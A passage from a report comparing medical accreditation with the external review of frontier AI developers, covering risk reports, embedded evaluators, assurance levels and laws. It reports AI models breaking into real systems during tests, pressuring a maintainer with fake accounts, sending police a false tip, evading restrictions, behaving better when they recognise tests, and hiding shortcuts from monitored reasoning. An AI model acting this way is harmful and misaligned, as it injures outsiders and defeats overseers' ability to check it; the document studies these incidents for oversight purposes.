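| Accreditation raises foreign schools' pass rates | A correlation, concentrated in the Caribbean in the earlier data |
| Accreditation reduces hospital readmissions | A small correlation, between groups of very different hospitals |
| LCME or ACGME accreditation produces better doctors | Unknown |
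| ACGME citations lead to better teaching | Unknown |

The ACGME could learn something about the last two without a new trial. Over five years, its random site visits (Section 3) would reach several hundred programmes. Researchers could compare these with similar programmes that were not selected, using later board results, residents' survey answers and perhaps computer records of their hours. The comparison would show whether the visits themselves have lasting effects, but it would miss deterrence, because every programme faces the same chance of a visit.

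## How frontier developers are examined today

Unlike medical accreditation, the examination of frontier developers follows no settled procedure. As of December 2026, it consists of reports that companies publish about themselves, tests that outsiders run on individual models, and reviews by outsiders working within Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the outside work depends on contracts that the developers signed voluntarily, some of them only weeks old.

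| | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the evidence | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's report on itself | The company, in its safety framework | The company | The company |
| An outside test of one model | The testers choose their methods, but nobody sets a pass mark | The company decides which version of the model to share, and the testers decide what to try on it | Whoever the contract allows |
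| Reviewers inside the company | The company and the reviewers negotiate the questions | The reviewers, within the access the company grants | The reviewers, after the company has removed confidential information |

### Companies' reports on themselves

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports in which it assesses the dangers of its own models. According to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 edition added 186 pages, nearly all new material. Mowshowitz credits the company with volunteering some alarming information, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

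Someone who reads only the public report can't test that presumption, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In public, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

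Anthropic's public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. A medical school has the same freedom when it picks two successes out of twelve attempts for the LCME's questionnaire. The wording also mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

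METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025, at first mostly by asking questions. In a pilot that year, METR received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, Anthropic supplied five passages it had cut from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR received much more than the public does, but Anthropic supplied every item, and a reviewer can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists.

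The terms could also be restrictive. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. To its credit, Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto can do harm, because a reviewer who expects trouble may soften a sentence in advance.

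### Tests of single models

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release. Testers get an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development, and apply their own methods. For GPT-5, they examined, among other things, whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

Such tests are now routine for major releases. METR published summaries of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Apollo Research, which specialises in studying whether AI models scheme against the people who run them, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo looked for strategic deception and sabotage and compared the model with its recent predecessors.

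The closest medical equivalent to private testing of AI models is a board examination, because a separate body writes the questions. But a doctor who fails isn't certified, whereas a developer whose model does badly can usually still decide for itself whether to release it. Brundage and colleagues add that contracts for tests involving non-public information are mostly one-offs with terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

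A test of one released model also misses the company's procedures and the models it uses only internally (Section 1). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, such as a misaligned model tampering with the training of its successor long before release. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Apollo's argument is a good one, even though Apollo has an interest in making it because it wants to be an embedded evaluator.

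METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined companies instead of single models. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public one. The exercise is the closest thing so far to an accreditation cycle because METR designed it to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

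### METR at Anthropic

Outside examiners began with short stays inside companies. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed vulnerabilities that METR hadn't known about.

Anthropic then went much further by giving a METR team "employee-like access", which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although a bank can't choose its examiners or end the arrangement.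 Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can require redactions, which cover "certain sensitive findings", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR may reveal that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a conclusion depended heavily on the redacted material.

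In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

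METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded, though it was very unsure, that AI's own contribution to research accounted for most of the acceleration. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Outside experts would be especially useful here because they might interpret the same figures differently.

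A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, refusing to give the committee the full report or the missing information, but conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason for confidentiality is serious. If AI is accelerating AI research, a detailed public account of how it does so could speed up the race. The LCME's reports on medical schools are also confidential, but an LCME survey team's full report goes to a separate committee that can change the team's ratings. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR has that role in this safety review.

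### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The work is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily hired credible partners, but calls the work a retreat from the pledge. Many safety researchers said much the same to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

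Each assessor has its own subject:

- **Apollo** is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
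- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will analyse training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The next table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI. The Apollo and Transluce details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's statement as Mowshowitz quotes it, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

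| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
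| Further limits on publishing | No veto over conclusions | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to use what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the reviewers may reveal about these limits | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether conclusions depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm | What they asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

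The rule about employees could matter a lot. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo reviewer that her team cut a safety test short to meet a launch date. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can prove it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI is reasonably concerned that one employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But LCME visitors can use what students tell them without the dean's confirmation.

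Transluce also cannot publish results about internal models, which is a large gap because those are the models Apollo worries about most. The contract partly offsets this by giving Transluce's full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. That committee is the nearest equivalent to the LCME's decision-making committee, but it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI.

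OpenAI can also ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles the company published in September include time to fix problems before findings are published. If an assessor finds a way to break into OpenAI's systems, publishing it the same day would be reckless. The case for delay is much weaker when the finding is about management. The LCME doesn't let a dean soften a bad finding by fixing the problem after the visit (Section 2).

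Disagreements about access have already started. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might not be able to tell whether the models would act against users. Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits on its work in its agreement.

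### The AI Assurance Levels

An "audit" could be a week of testing through a public website or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. A higher level doesn't mean that the company is safer, since an AAL-2 audit could provide good evidence that a company is dangerous.

| Level | What the auditors examine | How far they rely on the company's word | Status |
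|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavily | The best practice as of January 2026, and the recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less | A near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, organisational processes and risks | Auditors take few assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
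| AAL-4 | The same, with enough verification to rule out significant deception | Auditors can detect any deception that would materially change their findings | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach, and want research and pilot projects to make them workable and affordable. AAL-4 is difficult because a company could show auditors one version of a model and run another, or train a model on computers the auditors don't know about. To rule this out, the auditors would need a way to verify independently what the company's hardware is doing. They would also need access to secrets that no company currently shares with outsiders, so Brundage and colleagues suggest tools such as AI systems that analyse sensitive data and pass on only their conclusions.

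A full audit in this scheme covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. METR's work at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in its access and its reliance on primary evidence, but the October assessment covered only the acceleration of research. Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1. Neither company has had anything like a full AAL-2 audit, which would also examine security, social harms and how managers make decisions about safety.

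The LCME and the ACGME would probably rank around the second level of the scale, because they examine whole organisations but depend heavily on what schools and programmes submit.

### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to write policies, follow them and report serious incidents.

| | Main duties of the largest developers | Outside checking | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
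| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | No audit required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
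| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office oversees developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue is $600 million, while California's $1 million is 0.005%. The Commission has been able to impose the EU fines on developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which is the closest legal counterpart to withdrawing accreditation.

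The EU also comes closest to a standard that outsiders wrote. Independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, after consulting industry and others. The code sets out how a developer can satisfy the Act. Companies that sign it promise to have independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and can't find anyone qualified. Companies may use the second exception often while qualified evaluators are scarce. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in their own way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

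In California, a developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, which gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to fine than one that promises to run a named test before every release. The law limits this somewhat by listing topics the framework must cover and requiring the company to publish and justify any material change. California also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may matter more than the fines.

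In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required a yearly third-party audit, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois has since passed an audit requirement, and developers have pledged to the White House to use outside auditors (Section 1). Breaking the pledge would embarrass a company, but the pledge carries no penalty of its own. The federal government could still punish a developer without an audit law by using its general powers over AI companies, such as export controls and government purchasing.

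A private reviewer's negative verdict has no automatic consequences for a developer under the European, Californian or New York law. A regulator would have to act on the finding and show that the company had broken a particular duty. By contrast, when the LCME withdraws a medical school's accreditation, the licensing boards that rely on it don't need to investigate the school again.

### URAC's accreditation of health AI developers

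AI companies in one industry, health care, can already apply for accreditation. URAC, a nonprofit that accredits pharmacies, health insurers and other health organisations, launched a programme in September 2025 with one track for developers of AI tools and another for organisations that use them. A typical developer might sell software that drafts doctors' notes or flags suspicious scans. The standards cover how the company governs its AI work, manages risk, tests its tools and monitors them once they are in use.

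The steps resemble an LCME review on a smaller scale. The developer applies and submits its documents, and URAC's reviewers read them and ask about any gaps. The reviewers then check with the developer that its practice matches the documents, and a committee decides whether to accredit it. URAC's accreditations normally last three years.

The programme is voluntary, and no federal law requires a hospital to buy from an accredited developer. A company will apply mainly if its customers ask for accreditation or it hopes to stand out. It is unclear how many developers have applied. No accredited developer can have reached a first renewal yet, so it is too early to know whether accredited developers make safer tools.

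URAC shows that an accreditor can write standards for AI companies and offer a review without waiting for a law. But it designed the programme for tools that doctors, insurers and pharmacies use. A frontier developer could have excellent controls on a medical chatbot and poor ones on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Medical accreditation and its AI counterparts

| Part of medical accreditation | Nearest counterpart for frontier developers in December 2026 |
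|---|---|
| Standards written by an outside body | The EU code of practice, for companies that sign it; elsewhere, mostly the developer's own safety framework |
| Self-study | Company risk reports, such as Anthropic's |
| The students' own survey and the ACGME's survey of residents | None |
| Yearly data on every programme | Very little; California requires regular summaries of risks from internal use, which the state keeps confidential |
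| Site visit | METR at Anthropic; the assessors at OpenAI, with narrower access |
| Board examinations | Outside tests of single models, without a pass mark |
| A separate committee that reads the full report and decides | None outside the company; for Transluce's findings, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee receives the full version |
| A public accreditation status | None; METR publishes conclusions about risk, and URAC gives a status only to health AI organisations |
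| Citations with a deadline to fix the problem | None from private reviewers; the European Commission can order changes |
| Probation | None |
| Withdrawal of accreditation | The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the European market |
| Licensing boards and Medicare, which act on the accreditor's decision | None |
| The Education Department's recognition of accreditors | None yet; Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors |

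## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

An accreditor of AI developers would be worth having if its findings were accurate, stayed accurate for a while, and gave companies a reason to improve. The argument that the medical design would achieve this rests on six premises. Medicine doesn't fully satisfy all of them either, so the table shows how well each field meets them.

| Premise | Medical training | Frontier AI, December 2026 | Could the weakness in AI be repaired? |
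|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Experts agree on what good practice is | Holds in part | Holds in part | Yes, gradually |
| 2. Organisations change slowly enough for a finding to stay valid | Holds | Fails for models, holds in part for companies | Yes, with more frequent reviews |
| 3. There are enough qualified peers who aren't direct rivals | Holds | Holds in part | Yes, with money and time |
| 4. Insiders can report safely | Holds in part | Holds in part, but hardly tested | Yes, fairly cheaply |
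| 5. Outsiders can check results independently | Holds in part | Holds in part, but fails where a model can recognise a test of its conduct | Only partly, until research advances |
| 6. Losing approval is costly, and the threat is credible | Holds, though accreditors seldom carry it out | Fails | Yes, by law or through customers and insurers |

### Agreement on good practice

Medical educators agree that doctors should learn by treating patients under supervision and pass exams that someone else marks. They agree much less about details, such as how long an intern's shift should be.

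AI safety experts agree on less, but an accident in July 2026 widened their agreement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was giving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

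AISI no longer enables internet access by default. In October, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations after incidents of its own. The government tester and the company reached the same conclusion about containment despite having rather different interests.

But this agreement came only after something had gone wrong. A detailed standard written in June could easily have endorsed open internet access, because it makes a hacking exercise more realistic. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people. According to Cyber Daily, AISI explained that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models trained to behave well. If one of the world's most experienced testers didn't know in July whether the instructions were necessary, a committee drafting standards probably wouldn't have known either.

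An accreditor can start work while experts still disagree about a lot. Flexner could condemn schools that had no laboratories before experts agreed on the ideal curriculum. An early AI standard could require isolated test environments, complete records and prompt reporting of incidents without settling the best way to train a model. It would need frequent revision, but the LCME revises its questions every year and schools cope. The first premise therefore partly holds, and each well-investigated accident should strengthen it.

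### How long a finding stays true

Findings about AI models go out of date much faster than findings about residencies. A residency usually has much the same faculty, wards and patients as it had a year ago, so last year's findings are a decent guide to this year.

After the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for AISI in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to attack it. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

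| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

If an auditor had passed GPT-5.5 on this test, the result would have been misleading about GPT-6 Astra. A failing result for Mythos 5 would have been out of date by the time of Mythos 5.1, at least on these figures, which are hard to interpret for reasons covered under the fifth premise. OpenAI's rates rose with each model, while Anthropic's jumped from 8% to 60% and then fell almost to zero, so an auditor couldn't safely extrapolate a trend.

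A company's committees, staffing and habits change more slowly than its models. Brundage and colleagues would therefore review governance and safety culture thoroughly at intervals, monitor fast-changing systems automatically, and hold extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. The ACGME already combines yearly data with occasional visits, so this approach has some precedent in medicine.

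But even procedures can change quickly in AI. A report on Anthropic's testing methods completed in September 2026 would have described an arrangement that the company abandoned in October. The change was an improvement, but the report would still have left readers misinformed. So the second premise fails for models and holds only partly for companies. More frequent reviews should be affordable because there are only a handful of frontier developers to examine.

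### Qualified reviewers who are not rivals

The LCME visits about 155 schools every eight years, or roughly 19 a year. Each team has five or six people, so the LCME needs a little over 100 visitors a year, and it can choose them from a huge number of medical educators. A dean in Ohio loses very little if a school in Oregon turns out to be excellent, but an OpenAI engineer who spent a month inside Anthropic would learn things that would be very valuable to OpenAI.

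The closest peers are therefore unsuitable, and developers rely on outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and AISI. These organisations are small, but they would have few companies to audit. Anthropic hosts six METR staff. If each of the six companies that set January dates under the White House deal took a team of that size, the 36 people could begin the work, but full audits would need more people, including specialists in security, biology and management.

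A small field also makes it hard for reviewers to stay independent of the developers they assess. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 3 December 2026) presents a framework for explaining why particular traits spread during a model's training. The lead author works at Apollo, which is also assessing OpenAI, and the co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

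Joint research is a good way for an evaluator to learn how training works, and it hasn't silenced Apollo, whose complaint about limited access at OpenAI appeared in the press a day later. But an evaluator who hopes to write another paper with a company has a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry.

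A badly designed AI test can also do harm, whereas a clumsy question from an LCME visitor doesn't injure a patient. AISI's exercise was badly configured and had no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises built by a single outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner.

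AISI handled its own failure quite well. Its *Incident Report* explains that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI published an account a week later. Still, anyone who accredits AI auditors would have to check the auditors' security as well as their expertise. The third premise holds in part. Money and training can produce more qualified reviewers, but independence will be harder to achieve while the companies decide whom to let in.

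### Whether insiders can report safely

Medical students and residents can answer confidential surveys, but residents have suffered retaliation for complaining, and many falsify their work hours to protect their programmes.

An AI engineer has some advantages over a resident. A surgical resident who leaves after a dispute may struggle to complete her training elsewhere, whereas an experienced engineer can probably find another good job. California law also protects employees who report serious dangers from AI. But the engineer may own shares whose value would fall if an auditor reported a scandal. She may also work in a team so small that even an anonymous remark identifies her, and she may have signed agreements that leave her unsure what she can tell an outsider. Apollo's contract at OpenAI also limits what Apollo can publish from its conversations with employees.

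We don't know how these considerations balance out, because no outside body regularly surveys staff at frontier developers. If a company reports that nobody raised concerns with its auditors, its staff could be content or afraid to speak.

AI auditors have evidence that medical inspectors mostly lack, because AI agents leave transcripts of their work. These records don't depend on a witness's willingness to risk a bad reference. Auditors may therefore need human witnesses less to learn what a model did and more to learn what managers decided, such as whether somebody shortened a safety test to meet a launch date. The fourth premise holds in part, and an independent staff survey would be a cheap way to find out how far.

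### Independent checks and the incidents of 2026

Researchers could question the hours residents reported because hospital computers had recorded different hours. Board examinations and death rates are also evidence that a programme's leaders don't write. In AI, the nearest equivalents are outside tests of models and transcripts of what agents have done. In 2026, transcripts in particular showed that written safeguards could differ a good deal from practice.

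The four break-ins are an example. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July, after finding them in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts from exercises with internet access. These contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million went to a second stage, and found no others of similar or greater severity.

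The exercises were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the earliest break-in, and found it partly because it was preparing evidence for an outsider. This is a good argument for external review, since preparing for it can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. In the second stage of the larger search, Anthropic used Claude to examine the transcripts, so an auditor would want to check a sample by other means.

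Anthropic's October disclosures concerned less serious conduct. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes examples of a model running commands on someone else's server, working around a restriction to get data that required a fee or an access token, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

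One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip about having seen "someone matching the description", although the page gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police in the second week of October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

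Anthropic's written rules prohibited the model from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The rules didn't cover forms, and the model left the name and contact fields blank. On a narrow reading it obeyed every rule, so this looks like a means-ends gap. The exercises that were online by mistake had a policy-practice gap, because the setup didn't match its description. An auditor who read both sets of documents could have approved them and missed both problems.

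OpenAI has had incidents too. Bot Mutiny mentions some in which the company's agents broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government. An agent with enough access could also interfere with monitoring, for example by switching off some of the monitoring software because it was slowing down the agent's task. The company could still truthfully report that it monitors its agents, and an auditor who read only the policy wouldn't notice that some of the software was off.

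We can't infer from these cases how often safeguards fail, because the companies published most of them voluntarily, and a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more than one that searches none. The government has since reduced companies' discretion a little. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that officials told AI firms to notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. The same article mentions that Anthropic's agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

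Anthropic has also improved its controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. For the behaviour disclosed in October, Anthropic built tools that blocked every described case in the company's tests. The result is reassuring about those cases, but the engineers already knew what the tools had to catch. A school that knows which curriculum search the LCME will request has a similar advantage. An auditor could learn more by writing new cases and keeping them secret until the test.

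### When the system recognises the test

Medical candidates always know when they are taking a board examination, but this does little harm because knowing it doesn't help them remember how to treat sepsis. Knowing about a test matters more when it measures conduct. A surgeon may be more polite to a nurse when an inspector is present, and fewer patients die in American hospitals during inspection weeks. But being watched doesn't change the course of a blood infection, and inspectors can also look at what happened while they were away.

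The problem is deeper for AI auditors because the system they are testing may itself recognise that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two forms of this recognition, which bias the results in opposite directions.

| What the model's reasoning suggests | Likely effect on a test of conduct |
|---|---|
| The people or systems around it are simulated | The test may overstate how badly the model behaves in real use, because an attack seems to hurt nobody |
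| Somebody is testing whether it behaves well | The test may understate how badly the model behaves in real use, because it behaves better than usual |

The researchers looked for both in the models' written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret, because it might have attacked less often if it had taken the target to be real. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

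The results for Anthropic's newer models have the opposite problem. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time. The later Anthropic models made far fewer attacks but also suspected a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement.

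Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model attacks outsiders in 20% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, the auditor will see an attack rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 99%, the auditor will see 0.2%. The model will appear ten times safer, although it still attacks in 20% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests.

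Asking the model doesn't solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point in the July incident just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. During a long task, software condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it about the situation.

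After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even after 16 edits it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25. Five of the other six models tested this way had similar gaps between their answers and their actions, though the size of the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Anthropic found much the same when it edited the record of one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the setting was real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive action.

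This is like the policy-practice gap in a hospital, except that it occurs within a single system. CLER's visitors met many residents who would keep working through serious fatigue, although their programmes had to teach them how to manage it. If the visitors had only tested residents' knowledge of fatigue, they would have learned little about what residents did when tired.

The written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by inferring, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep one. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the reasoning made it look acceptable.

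A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may also behave well in ordinary use if it often suspects a test there, but only until it gets better at telling the two apart. It is more sensible to follow AISI's advice than to rely on this effect. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Auditors can also study transcripts from ordinary use, although these may contain customers' secrets and cover only situations that have already occurred.

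### Penalised reports at Google and in hospitals

A model's written reasoning is useful to auditors only if training hasn't made it less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning a good score without properly doing the task, such as by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

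In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the telltale words would have thought the model was improving quickly. Google also had a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and mentions stayed roughly constant in that run. That makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the drop.

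This closely resembles what happened when the ACGME attached penalties to residents' reports of long hours. In both cases the reports became less trustworthy, and researchers could tell only by checking other evidence, such as the finished solutions or the hospital's computer records.

The mechanisms differ, though, because a resident who falsifies her hours knows the truth and decides to hide it, whereas training adjusts a model so that penalised wording becomes less likely. Google's figures don't show that the model intended to conceal anything, and they can be explained without such intent. The ACGME could try to make honesty safer, while a developer can simply not apply the penalty to the written reasoning.

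The effects on conduct also differed. Residents worked fewer hours under the ACGME's limits, so the rule changed what they did as well as what they reported. In Google's run, the signs of shortcuts increased. The hospital evidence therefore doesn't imply that every penalty is useless, and one small training run can't show how a whole company would respond to an audit. An auditor should at least find out whether a developer has trained on a model's reasoning before relying on that reasoning.

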